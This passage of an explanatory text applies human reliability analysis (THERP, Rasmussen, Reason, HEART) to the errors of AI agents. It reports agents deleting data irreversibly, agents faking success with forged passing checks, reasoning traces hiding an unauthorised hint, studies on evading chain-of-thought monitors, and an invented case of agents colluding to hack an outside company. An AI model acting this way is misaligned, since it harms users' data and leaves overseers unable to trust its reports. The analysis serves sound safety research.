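Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which suggests that a long context reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The task was the same in each condition, so differences in difficulty can't explain this drop. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a history full of errors makes another error a likely continuation. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that worked through a reasoning trace before answering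 didn't show the effect.

The effect of earlier text may also differ between parts of a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which models kept a written counter, which they read back and updated at every step. Blocks of text inserted into the context damaged the counter far more than they damaged the work on each item. THERP can accommodate such differences because the analyst may choose different levels of dependence for errors of omission and errors of commission.

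These tasks are much simpler than repairing software, where an error can also affect later steps through the environment. An agent that breaks a file makes its next step harder even if the error is no longer in the model's context. A reasoning trace may prevent the model from imitating its own errors, but it doesn't repair the file. The dependence that Rahman and colleagues measured could come from the model's context, the damaged environment, the difficulty of the task or a combination of these, and their figures don't show how much each contributed.

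An analyst could measure how one error by a machine operator changes the chance of later errors, because a machine's run, unlike a human's, can be restarted from a saved state. A developer can save the state just before a wrong step, replace that step with a correct one in one copy, and continue both copies many times. The difference in later error rates would be the effect of the error on that task. In a third copy, the developer could repair the files but leave the wrong step in the context, to isolate the effect of its text.

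Until someone runs such tests, an analyst can use the measured rates to forecast how errors will cluster in similar work. The rates are a poor basis for deciding how to prevent errors, because removing earlier errors from the context would help if the model is imitating them but would do little if the task is too hard.

### Recovery by agents

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent solves the task despite an earlier mistake. This happened in 30.5 per cent of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. To judge whether agents noticed their mistakes, the researchers used language models to look for an acknowledgement in the agent's later reasoning. The models found none in 38.5 per cent of these runs. Most of the acknowledgements followed an error message. Without an error message, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

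The results differed sharply between types of task. In software engineering, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76 per cent of cases, but they still solved the task 72 per cent of the time. In computer use, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19 per cent of the time. Agents analysing biological data often failed to notice their mistakes and often failed to recover, but there were few such runs.

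Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. A failing software test reveals a mistake that the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the repair. In computer use, an agent may know that something is wrong but have no reliable way to check a solution. The calibration example in the Handbook is similar to software testing, since the technician discovers the faulty setup through the instruments rather than through vigilance.

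This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers didn't vary the feedback while keeping the task the same, and errors in the computer-use tasks may have been harder to recover from. A terminal prints error messages too. The preprint still has placeholders for some of the recovery analyses, and Rahman and colleagues describe these results as "directional" because the samples are smaller than for their main findings.

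Within each type of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that did not, with rates differing by at most two percentage points. Recovery in HRA requires both noticing and correcting an error, so an analyst who gave an agent credit for noticing alone would overestimate its reliability. An agent's acknowledgement of a mistake is also uncertain evidence that it noticed, because reasoning traces can be inaccurate.

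Judging recovery by the final result also hides some harm. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files, and three-quarters of them were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 runs with an irreversible, destructive action still counted as solved, depending on which language model did the audit. A catalogue of machine errors therefore needs separate entries for whether the agent completed the task and whether it undid the error.

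### One model checking another

Developers often use one language model to check the work of another. In a THERP analysis, such a checker is a recovery factor, and the analyst needs the probability that it misses an error. The checker has to examine the whole run, not just the last step, because about 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct in itself.

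Rahman and colleagues tested six models as checkers. Even the best at each type of task found the exact first mistake in only 27 per cent of the faulty software runs and 32 per cent of the faulty computer-use runs. The checkers were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but they also raised many false alarms. The published figures for two of the models imply the following rates:

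| Checker and type of task | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software engineering | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software engineering | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught 98 per cent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged four out of five correct ones. Newer models may do better, but any test of them should report both rates, because a checker that rejected every run would catch 100 per cent of the faulty ones. False alarms can also do harm, since they may lead an agent to "correct" work that was right.

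Training can improve a checker. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the step labels and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. The success rate on a set of terminal tasks was 90.2 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On a set of software repairs, the rate rose less, from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent. However, choosing between finished attempts is easier than repairing a faulty one, and it works only if at least one attempt has succeeded.

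As in a power plant, a second checker may tend to miss the same errors as the first. GPT-5.5 missed 18 per cent of the faulty software runs. If a second checker were equally good and fully independent, together they would miss about 3 per cent. With high dependence, they would miss about 11 per cent by THERP's formula.

Research on how models answer test questions suggests that their errors are unlikely to be independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and designs. Using another company's model as the checker therefore doesn't guarantee independence. The 60 per cent can't be converted into a THERP dependence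 level, because it measures agreement on wrong answers rather than missed errors in a long run.

Asking the same model to reread its work is like adding up the column in the tax return example again in the same direction. Starting a new session removes the earlier reasoning from the context, but the model may still misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A software test adds different evidence, unless the agent wrote the test from the same misunderstanding.

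An analyst can measure how well any of these arrangements works by running the checker on a sample of the agent's own labelled errors. The fraction it misses already includes any dependence between the checker and the agent, so the analyst can use it directly in the event tree. A miss rate measured on another agent's errors is not a direct substitute, because the checker may share more blind spots with one agent than with another.

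## Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels

THERP's tables cover operators who follow a procedure badly in much more detail than operators who misunderstand an accident. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen thought the two needed different models. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) complained that reliability engineers, under pressure to predict, had made "premature attempts" to quantify human performance. He wanted first to classify that performance by how people control their actions.

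### Three kinds of performance

At the skill level, people act smoothly and automatically once they have formed an intention, as when riding a bicycle or playing a musical instrument. Conscious control is limited to general instructions such as "be careful, the road is slippery", and people usually can't explain how they perform the action or what information they use.

At the rule level, people follow a stored rule or procedure in a familiar situation. They may have learned it from experience, from a colleague or from instructions such as a recipe, and they can usually describe it. They often don't state the goal to themselves, because the situation brings the rule to mind and the rule has worked before.

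People work at the knowledge level when they have no rule for the situation. They state the goal, form a plan, and test it either by trial and error or against a mental model of how the system works. This is slow, and people can attend to only a few parts of the problem at once. Rasmussen observed that people therefore prefer chains of simple steps and seldom go back to develop an alternative.

The level depends on the person as well as the task. A learner changes gear by rule, while an experienced driver does it without thinking. People also use several levels at once, for example by planning a new route while steering automatically.

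### Signals, signs and symbols

The same instrument reading can serve a different purpose at each level. A signal is a continuous measure that guides movement and has no further meaning. A sign triggers or changes a stored rule. A symbol stands for some property of the system, so the operator can reason with it. Rasmussen illustrates all three with a flowmeter, and one operator could meet them in a single event:

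1. The operator adjusts a valve to hold the flow at a set point, continuously correcting any deviation. The reading is a signal.
2. The operator closes the valve, but the meter still shows a flow. The usual rule for this reading is to recalibrate the meter, so the reading is now a sign.
3. After recalibration, the meter still shows a flow. No rule covers this, so the operator thinks about how the pipe, valve and meter are connected and suspects a leak. The reading has become a symbol.

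The last change is the hardest. Rasmussen quotes two operators from Three Mile Island, who testified to Congress after the 1979 accident. One had seen a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and concluded the system held too much water, when the reactor was in fact losing coolant. He was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. The other said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to use, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

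### Reason's model of switching

Practice moves a task down from the knowledge level towards the skill level, and an unfamiliar situation moves it back up. The British psychologist James Reason built these movements into his generic error-modelling system (GEMS). In GEMS, people begin with routine action at the skill level and check from time to time that things are going to plan. If a check reveals a problem, they look for a familiar pattern and apply the matching rule. They reason from a mental model only when they run out of rules.

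In this model, people can go wrong in two ways. They may not check at the right moment, so the routine continues, or they may stay at the rule level too long. Johnson writes in the lecture notes *GEMS* that people prefer even wrong rules to the effort of the knowledge level. The crew at Three Mile Island who kept looking for a procedure fit this description.

Both weak points produce what Reason called "strong but wrong" errors, in which a well-established response takes over where it doesn't apply. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) gives the example of a bus driver in Wales who, in 1982, took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest that he had not had in mind that he was driving a double-decker. His error was at the skill level, where habits of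 this kind account for about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips.

A doctor makes a rule-level error by diagnosing flu in a child with a fever during a flu epidemic and missing the signs of meningitis. The rule "fever during an epidemic means flu" is usually right. Reason explains errors like this by proposing that, in general, when attention, memory or information is incomplete, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context.

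For many errors, an analyst who knows what an operator usually does can guess both where an error is likely and which wrong action the operator will take. Reason's *Human Error* (1990) describes errors at the skill and rule levels as largely predictable for this reason, and errors at the knowledge level as variable. At the knowledge level, the operator has no established response, and the error depends on what the operator happens to believe about the system.

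### How errors divide among the levels

The usual figures for the three levels also go back to Reason's book. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an article on an aviation safety site, gives them as follows:

| Level | Share of all errors | Noticed by the person who made them | Noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 61% | 86% | about 70% |
| Rule | 27% | 73% | about 50% |
| Knowledge | 11% | 70% | about 25% |

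Skilled actions account for the most errors in the first column because people perform far more of them. They become the most reliable of the three when errors are divided by opportunities, as the definition of HEP requires. Suppose that 100 errors divide in these proportions among 10,000 skilled actions, 500 uses of a rule and 50 novel problems. The error probabilities would be about 0.006, 0.05 and 0.22. These numbers of opportunities are invented, but aircraft mechanics' errors follow the same order once researchers adjust for opportunity.

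The percentages are rough averages and shouldn't be applied directly to a control room. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes one of the small laboratory studies from this period, in which Allwood had 16 people solve two statistics problems while thinking aloud. Errors in carrying out a step made up 62 per cent of the total, and the participants noticed 87 per cent of them. Errors in choosing a method made up 21 per cent, and the participants noticed 52 per cent of those.

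In the other study, by Rizzo and colleagues, 16 people made 1,277 errors while using a database and noticed 1,097 of them. When the task stayed much the same between sessions, they missed 5 per cent of skill-level errors and 32 per cent of knowledge-level errors. When the task's complexity varied, the two rates were nearly equal, at 16 and 18 per cent. Whether people are worse at noticing knowledge-level errors therefore depends on the task.

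### A remedy for each level

Different errors need different remedies. More training wouldn't have helped the bus driver much, because he already knew the route well. A height warning in the cab might have interrupted his habit where conditions had changed. The doctor needs practice with the exceptions, and a prompt to look for signs that rule out flu. An operator facing a new kind of accident needs displays that show how the plant is working, and perhaps a colleague who hasn't yet settled on an explanation.

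In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen turned this into a principle for designing displays. A display should support all three levels without forcing operators to work at a higher level than the task requires. If operators have to calculate a safety margin from four separate dials, the designer has turned a simple check into a reasoning problem, which they can get wrong in new ways.

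### Cummings's fourth level

Engineers also used the levels to decide which tasks to give to machines. In a 2014 article, *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, added expertise as a fourth level, above knowledge. Experts use judgement and intuition, built up over long experience, to act when the situation is highly uncertain. Cummings argued that uncertainty increases from each level to the next and that the case for automation weakens accordingly:

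- Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, provided that sensors reliably report the state of the system and any errors.
- Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested.
- For knowledge-based tasks, automation can help people to organise and filter information.
- For tasks that need expertise, human reasoning is superior, and the machine should assist.

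The scheme suits an autopilot. Holding an aircraft at a set altitude means measuring a deviation and correcting it, much like the operator's work with the flowmeter, and control engineers can build a machine that does this very reliably. Diagnosing an unfamiliar combination of failures is much harder to program.

Language models fit the scheme less well. By 2026 they could solve some problems in research mathematics, which belong at the top two levels, yet agents built on them still issued invalid commands, such as tool calls that lacked a required value. These examples suggest, but don't establish, that machines reverse the human order and do better at knowledge-level tasks than at skill-level ones.

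That conclusion confuses the number of errors with their probability. A mathematician who proves a theorem also makes typing mistakes. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, 20 of them invalid, and fails six of ten research problems. Its error probability is 0.02 for commands and 0.6 for research problems, which is the same order as for people. To show a reversal, researchers would have to measure both probabilities for the same agent. They would also have to count every attempt, because a developer can run an agent on a mathematical problem many times and keep the one correct proof, whereas a command that deletes a file takes effect the first time.

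The evidence does undermine another part of the scheme, the assumption that a machine will be dependable at whatever people find routine. If the error rate was constant in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the best model's failures over 15 turns imply that it got at least 4.5 per cent of simple additions wrong. Reasoning traces helped, but an autopilot can hold its altitude without deliberating. Before giving a language-model agent a routine task, a designer needs to know the agent's measured error rate on that task rather than rely on where the task falls on a human scale.

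### Short answers and long reasoning

If the level at which people perform a task is a poor guide to how a machine performs it, the levels may still have counterparts inside the machine. One possible counterpart is the difference between answering directly and reasoning at length, since many language models can do both. A direct answer resembles skill- or rule-based performance, while a long reasoning trace resembles knowledge-based performance, in which a person works from a mental model.

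The resemblance has some practical value. Reasoning at length takes more time and resources, as it does for people, but it can prevent errors that a direct answer would contain. In Reason's model, however, people move up a level because they have noticed a problem. With a language model, the developer may fix the amount of reasoning in advance, or separate software may choose it based on the wording of the request. Some models vary the length of their reasoning themselves, but a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model has detected anything unusual.

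A long trace also doesn't show that the model is working out something new. It may be writing out a standard solution that occurs many times in its training data, which is closer to following a recipe. People can also follow a long procedure without understanding it, so length is a poor test of level for them too. Rasmussen used people's verbal reports to identify levels, partly because people can report rules but not skills. This test doesn't work for language models, because they can produce an explanation for any answer, whether or not it reflects what produced the answer.

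### Familiarity and altered puzzles

The other candidate is familiarity. A situation is familiar to an operator who has met it often, and a problem might be familiar to a model if its training data contain many similar ones. Developers seldom publish those data, so outsiders usually have to estimate familiarity from how common a text is on the internet. Researchers can still test whether a model has a strong-but-wrong tendency. If it does, it should give the usual answer to a well-known puzzle even after someone has changed the puzzle to make that answer wrong.

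Shelly Soffer and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025). One puzzle was an old riddle in which a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers changed the text to state that the father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that it was the mother. They also altered a standard dilemma about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, so that the parents had already agreed to it. Some models still discussed overriding the parents' refusal.

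These examples resemble the doctor's error with meningitis. The text contained the fact that ruled out the usual answer, but the model gave the usual answer anyway. These few cases show that the error can happen, but not how often it does.

Two larger tests from 2025 used school and competition problems. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Kai Yan and colleagues changed a phrase in elementary problems so that the familiar solution no longer applied. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much as 60 per cent of their performance, even though these two models reason at length before answering.

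A lower score doesn't by itself demonstrate a strong-but-wrong error, because the altered problem may be harder. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues partly addressed this difficulty in *MATH-Perturb* by making two versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. In one version the original method still worked, and in the other a small change to the wording made it fail. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points on the second kind. Some of that fall probably reflects harder mathematics, but the researchers also found models applying the original method without checking whether it still worked.

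A model's wrong answers are the best evidence of whether habit or difficulty caused a failure. Habit is a likely explanation if the model fails an altered puzzle by giving the answer to the original, but difficulty is more likely if its wrong answers are scattered. An equally hard puzzle with no famous original would provide a further comparison, since a strong-but-wrong tendency should not cause errors there.

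Researchers can also look for the error in reasoning traces. Doohyuk Jang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (also 2025), gave models mathematical problems and puzzles with an unusual condition added. In the traces, models read the condition and then set it aside, sometimes by supposing that it was a mistake in the question. A person at the rule level may likewise explain away an instrument reading that doesn't fit. But the models did this during long reasoning, which the first analogy would place at the knowledge level, so the two proposed analogies place the same error at different levels.

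These models are now old, and later ones may do much better on the same puzzles. Improvement would be hard to interpret, because altered puzzles can enter the training data once they are published and become familiar too, so each new test needs new alterations.

### No matching switch

The experiments support a similarity in how the errors look from outside, but they don't show that a model has three levels or moves between them. In people, the levels differ in how much attention the action takes, whether the person can describe it, and how the person uses information, so an observer has some independent grounds for saying that an operator has moved from one level to another. A language model produces both a routine command and a step in a proof by the same process of continuing text. Researchers may yet find distinct modes inside that process, but they need not match skill, rule and knowledge.

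Rasmussen argued that a computer program is an adequate theory of human thinking only if it also reproduces human limits and errors, because many different mechanisms can produce the same successful performance. Language models partly meet this standard. They make strong-but-wrong errors, as people do, but a model's routine additions improved when it reasoned through them, whereas people's skilled routines run with little attention.

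An analyst can still use the strong-but-wrong error to search for failures without assigning the agent to a level. Suppose an agent usually updates a customer database with the same command, but one customer's records are now under a legal hold and must not be changed. The analyst can run the task repeatedly with the hold stated in the instructions, then repeatedly with it stated only in a file the agent opens during the task. For each version, the share of runs in which the agent issues the usual command anyway estimates the error probability. The difference between the two estimates indicates whether moving the warning would help.

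## Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

An agent that runs its usual command on customer records under a legal hold may have overlooked the hold, misjudged what it covers, or knowingly ignored it. The damage to the records is the same, but each case needs a different fix. James Reason's best-known classification separates such cases by what the person intended.

### Four questions about intention

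In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by asking a short series of questions. He discusses violations separately, so the last question below uses the definition in *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, a guide from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator.

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary and doesn't count as an error.
2. Did the action go as intended? If not, the person has made a slip (the action came out wrong) or had a lapse (they forgot a step).
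3. Was the plan sound? If the action went as intended but the plan was wrong, the person has made a mistake.
4. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, they have committed a violation.

James Reason notes that ignoring a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation. A violation can also succeed, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to catch a ferry and catches it.

In Reason's wording, the third question is whether the action achieved what the person wanted. HSE's definition of an error also requires an undesirable outcome. But a sound plan can fail through bad luck, and a poor one can succeed. To include harmless errors, as Swain and Guttmann wanted, a cataloguer has to judge the plan itself.

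### Examples and remedies

Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, argued that different types of error have different mechanisms and need different kinds of risk management.

**Slips.** Reason once put cat food in a teapot, which the Flight Safety Foundation uses as an example of a slip. *Human error and non compliance*, HPOG's briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an operator who means to close circuit breaker A but closes the identical-looking breaker B next to it. At a chemical works, a chemist transposed two figures when calculating how much of a base to add to each of two reactions, and nobody checked the calculations. According to HSE, one reaction ran with only 70 per cent of the base it needed, and the explosion destroyed the plant. Training would not have helped any of these people, because they already knew what to do. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*,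 from the Irish regulator HSA, suggests standardising the design of controls.

Someone who comes home to find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table has had a lapse, as has the technician in the Handbook who forgets to put a diesel generator back in service. Reason expects omissions to be the most common error, because people can leave out a step when forming a plan, holding it in memory, carrying it out or checking progress. Interruptions make omissions more likely, since people may think they got further than they did. Reminders and checklists help. Reason found that most kinds of slip and lapse are more frequent in the young, perhaps because older people rely more on lists and calendars.

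A cook who doubles the oven temperature to bake a cake in half the time makes a **mistake**, because they do what they intended but the plan burns the cake. An old wire left in a signal box caused the signal failure behind the 1988 train crash at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people. The technician who rewired the box habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them, and Reason classes this habit as a bad rule. A reminder to follow his usual method would not have helped the technician, who needed better training and someone to test his work. Mistakes can go unnoticed for longer than slips because, as Reason points out, it isn't always obvious what the right plan would have been.

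Speeding on an empty road is an everyday **violation**. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet investigators blamed "deliberate, systematic and numerous violations" of safety procedures by the operators, although HSE notes that the causes are much debated. Reminders do little for people who remember a rule but consider it pointless. HSE traces violations to peer pressure, unworkable rules and incomplete understanding. It recommends making rules practical, explaining them, involving staff in writing them, and making violations harder to commit and easier to detect.

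The outcome alone doesn't reveal the type of error. In Reason's medical examples, one doctor writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. Another uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease, and a third doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting, so both make mistakes. All three prescribe the wrong dose, but training on kidney disease wouldn't help the first doctor avoid the slip.

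### What takes the place of intention in a machine

Investigators find out what people intended by asking them or by inferring it from their behaviour. An AI agent may write its next step in a reasoning trace before it acts, so an analyst can compare the stated plan with the action without relying on anyone's memory of the event.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space without touching customer data:

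| Reasoning trace | Action | Closest human type |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to delete the temporary folder | Deletes the folder next to it | Slip |
| Plans to delete the temporary folder and then restart a service | Deletes the folder but never restarts the service | Lapse |
| Concludes, wrongly, that an old folder is worthless | Deletes the old folder | Mistake |
| Notes that a folder holds customer data and is off limits | Deletes it anyway | Violation |

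The third case resembles a real run that Rahman and colleagues describe. When the disk filled up, the agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The command worked as the agent had planned, so the error was in the plan.

Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions while diagnosing failed runs. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define an "action mismatch" as an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, which is close to a slip. Their software uses a language model to check whether the purpose of one step agrees with the command that followed.

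In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between departing from a correct plan and forming the wrong one. They studied 170 failed runs on tasks such as retail customer service and cloud-service incidents, and labelled the first failure in each run from which the agent did not recover. Judging by their figures, agents departed from a plan or instruction in about 24 per cent of the runs and formed the wrong plan in about 8 per cent. Three people who independently labelled 30 of the runs agreed closely.

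These shares don't translate directly into slips and mistakes. The first category includes ignoring a company policy, which could be a slip, a lapse or a violation. The largest category, at about 31 per cent, is misinterpreting the output of a tool, which could be a slip or a mistake. Reason treats some misreadings as slips, such as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it is usually green at that point. If the driver read the signal correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, that would be a mistake. Barke and colleagues also use "intent" to mean what the user wanted, which they compare with the agent's plan, whereas Reason's classification concerns the intention of the person acting.

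### Action faults and planning faults

Rahman and colleagues drew up a list of 88 categories of error in ten families before they classified any mistakes. The language model that separated new faults from consequences of earlier ones also assigned each wrong step to a category. The 6,967 mistakes, all from software and computer-use runs, fell into 78 of the categories:

| Family | Share of all mistakes | New faults within the family |
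|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning and inference | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% |
| Ending the task | 2.7% | 62% |
| Checking and testing | 2.6% | 43% |
| Reading output | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% |
| Form of the answer | 0.9% | 68% |

The action family includes any command that was invalid or had the wrong settings, so the first two rows do not correspond exactly to slips and mistakes. If an agent tries to run a program that it wrongly believes is installed, the command fails. In Reason's terms this is a mistake, because the action matched the plan and the plan rested on a false belief.

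Only one of the 14 action categories directly matches the definition of a slip. It covers actions that don't carry out the agent's own stated intent, when that intent was correct. But an analyst can't get a reliable slip rate from it, because two language models that classified the same mistakes agreed poorly on individual categories (kappa = 0.30, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed better on families (0.66) and on whether a fault was new (0.64), so Rahman and colleagues base their conclusions on these broader labels.

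They describe action faults as mostly symptoms, because about two-thirds were consequences of earlier mistakes. Planning and reasoning together accounted for 46 per cent of first mistakes but only 35 per cent of all mistakes, while action accounted for 24 per cent of first mistakes. But the action family is so large that it still contains the most new faults. The table implies about 1,100 in action, 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. Better planning would therefore leave many errors.

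### Whether reasoning traces can be trusted

A trace is useful evidence of intention only if it reflects what produced the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39 per cent of the time.

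One hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When the models used this hint, Claude mentioned it in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent. The traces therefore usually left out the fact an analyst would most need to identify a violation.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model can easily leave something out of its reasoning trace if it can solve the problem without writing it down. When they gave models harder tasks that required working through intermediate steps in the text, the models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor unless they received substantial help, such as detailed instructions on how to hide it.

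Both studies used models that are now old, and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a long piece of work. But their results suggest treating the plan an agent states in its trace differently from the reasons it gives. An analyst can check the plan against the next command. The reasons are harder to verify, but the analyst needs them to tell a mistake from a violation. A trace that doesn't mention a risk is especially weak evidence of why the agent acted. Rahman and colleagues found that agents acknowledged no risk in 97 per cent of the unsafe actions their audit flagged, but this doesn't show whether the risk influenced the action.

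When an agent's action doesn't match its written plan, the plan may never have controlled the action. An analyst can test this by changing the plan in the trace and rerunning the agent many times from just before the action. If the agent usually follows the new plan, the plan influences the action, and it is reasonable to call a mismatch a slip. If the agent does the same thing whatever the plan, the analyst should disregard the plan when classifying the error.

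Some agents provide no visible reasoning to compare with their actions. This was true of the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected from OpenHands, a system for running coding agents. An analyst can still record that such an agent changed the wrong file, but can't tell from the run alone whether it had planned to.

### Lapses when nothing has been forgotten

In people, a lapse is a failure of memory. Reason divides these failures into information that a person never took in properly, information lost from storage, and information that the person can't recall when needed. An agent's context makes it possible to separate similar cases, because a log can show exactly what text the model received at each step. If the agent ignores an instruction not to email customers, the analyst can find out which of these applies:

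- The instruction was never in the context. Nobody would say that the agent had forgotten it.
- The instruction was in the context earlier, but the surrounding software removed it or summarised it too briefly. This is the closest case to human forgetting.
- The instruction was still in the context, but the agent didn't use it.

The last case has no exact human counterpart. It resembles failing to recall a familiar name, except that the model has the complete text in its input. It also resembles overlooking a line on a page, which Reason would class as a failure of detection, not memory. Bi and colleagues call this case "context miss" and have a separate category, "insufficient context", for essential information that is missing from the input.

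The memory and context family made up only 1.2 per cent of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified, but this probably underestimates lapses. One of its categories, "retrieval failure", covers cases where relevant information is in the context but the agent doesn't retrieve it when needed. The language model never assigned this category, but it did assign "ignored evidence", a category in the reasoning family for failing to use information gathered earlier in the run. The two definitions overlap so much that the absence of retrieval failures may be due more to the labels than to the agents.

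"Lapse" is therefore a useful name for an error form, meaning what an error looks like from outside. In a lapse, the agent leaves out a step that it had planned or that its instructions required. The term doesn't identify the error mechanism, meaning what produced the error inside the operator. The mechanism matters when choosing a remedy. More room in the context would help if the software had removed the instruction, but not if the instruction was still there. In that case, the developer could repeat it just before the relevant step, or have the software block emails to customers.

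### What human reliability analysis leaves out

THERP covers well-meant rule-breaking but not malevolent behaviour such as sabotage. In the draft Handbook published by the NRC, Swain and Guttmann warn analysts not to assume that people always do what they are told, because the resulting error probabilities would be too low.

*Human factors*, from the Australian offshore safety regulator NOPSEMA, also excludes sabotage from human error. It counts a violation as a human error if the violation doesn't achieve what the person wanted, or if it has harmful effects that they didn't anticipate. A saboteur who causes damage has achieved what they wanted, and NOPSEMA leaves such cases to disciplinary procedures.

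This boundary suits a plant where the staff share the aim of running it safely. Reliability analysts study how well-meaning people fall short of that aim, and security staff deal with people who don't share it. A developer can't assume that an AI agent shares the developer's aim, because training may teach it to pursue something slightly different, such as a high test score instead of the work the test is supposed to measure.

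Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose it. The researchers had not anticipated this behavior and discovered it among the mistakes that fitted none of their 88 categories. Faking success leaves the work undone, so it isn't a well-meant shortcut, but it need not be sabotage. An analysis that allowed only for those two would leave it out.

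### Whether a machine can commit a violation

Such conduct can be hard to classify. In an invented example, many copies of an agent take part in a cybersecurity evaluation in which each is supposed to work alone. They find a way to exchange messages, and together they break into an outside company's systems to learn how the evaluation is scored.

When agents work together on an attack, it is not a slip, because they haven't each issued a wrong command by accident. It is also not a simple mistake, in which an operator chooses a poor way to reach the assigned goal. Nobody asked the agents to find out how the scoring works, and breaking in may be an effective way to do that.

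There is a good case for calling the attack a violation, because the agents go beyond the limits of the evaluation through coordinated activity. The label is also useful because investigators of human violations ask what made breaking the rule attractive, such as pressure to keep production going. Here they would ask whether training or scoring had rewarded similar behaviour. Developers can also apply two of HSE's remedies directly, by making such actions harder to carry out and easier to detect.

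A violation requires the operator to know the rule and break it deliberately. An agent assigned to attack computer systems in a cybersecurity evaluation could wrongly treat an outside company as part of the exercise, which would be a mistake about the scope of the task rather than a violation. Reasoning traces can help to distinguish the two, but they may leave out what influenced the action. The number of agents involved adds less evidence than it seems to, because agents that share a model and read each other's messages don't decide independently. The label "violation" may also suggest resentment, low morale or a guilty conscience, which the definition of a machine operator doesn't imply.

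"Violation" reasonably describes what the agents do, as long as nobody reads it as a finding about their state of mind. To keep behavior separate from state of mind, a catalogue could record whether a limit applied, whether its text was in the agent's context, whether the agent crossed it, and whether the trace mentioned it. Developers could then repeat the task in a closed simulation with the limit stated more clearly. If the agents stopped crossing it, misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation, and clearer instructions might be enough. If they continued, the developers would have to change the training or block the action.

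## Performance shaping factors and error-producing conditions in human methods

Unclear instructions are one of many conditions that make an error more likely. THERP partly accounts for such conditions, but they largely determine the estimate in two later methods, HEART and SPAR-H. In both, the analyst chooses a task type from a short list, looks up its nominal error probability, and multiplies that probability by a number for each condition that applies.

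### HEART

Jeremy Williams, a British ergonomist, introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1986. The analyst first finds the generic task type that best fits the task:

| Type | Description | Nominal error probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| B | Changing or restoring a system's state in a single attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
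| C | Complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| D | Fairly simple task, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| E | Routine, well-practised, quick task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
| F | Changing or restoring a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| G | Very familiar routine task, done several times an hour by a skilled and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |
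| H | Responding to a system command with help from an automated system that interprets the situation correctly | 0.00002 |

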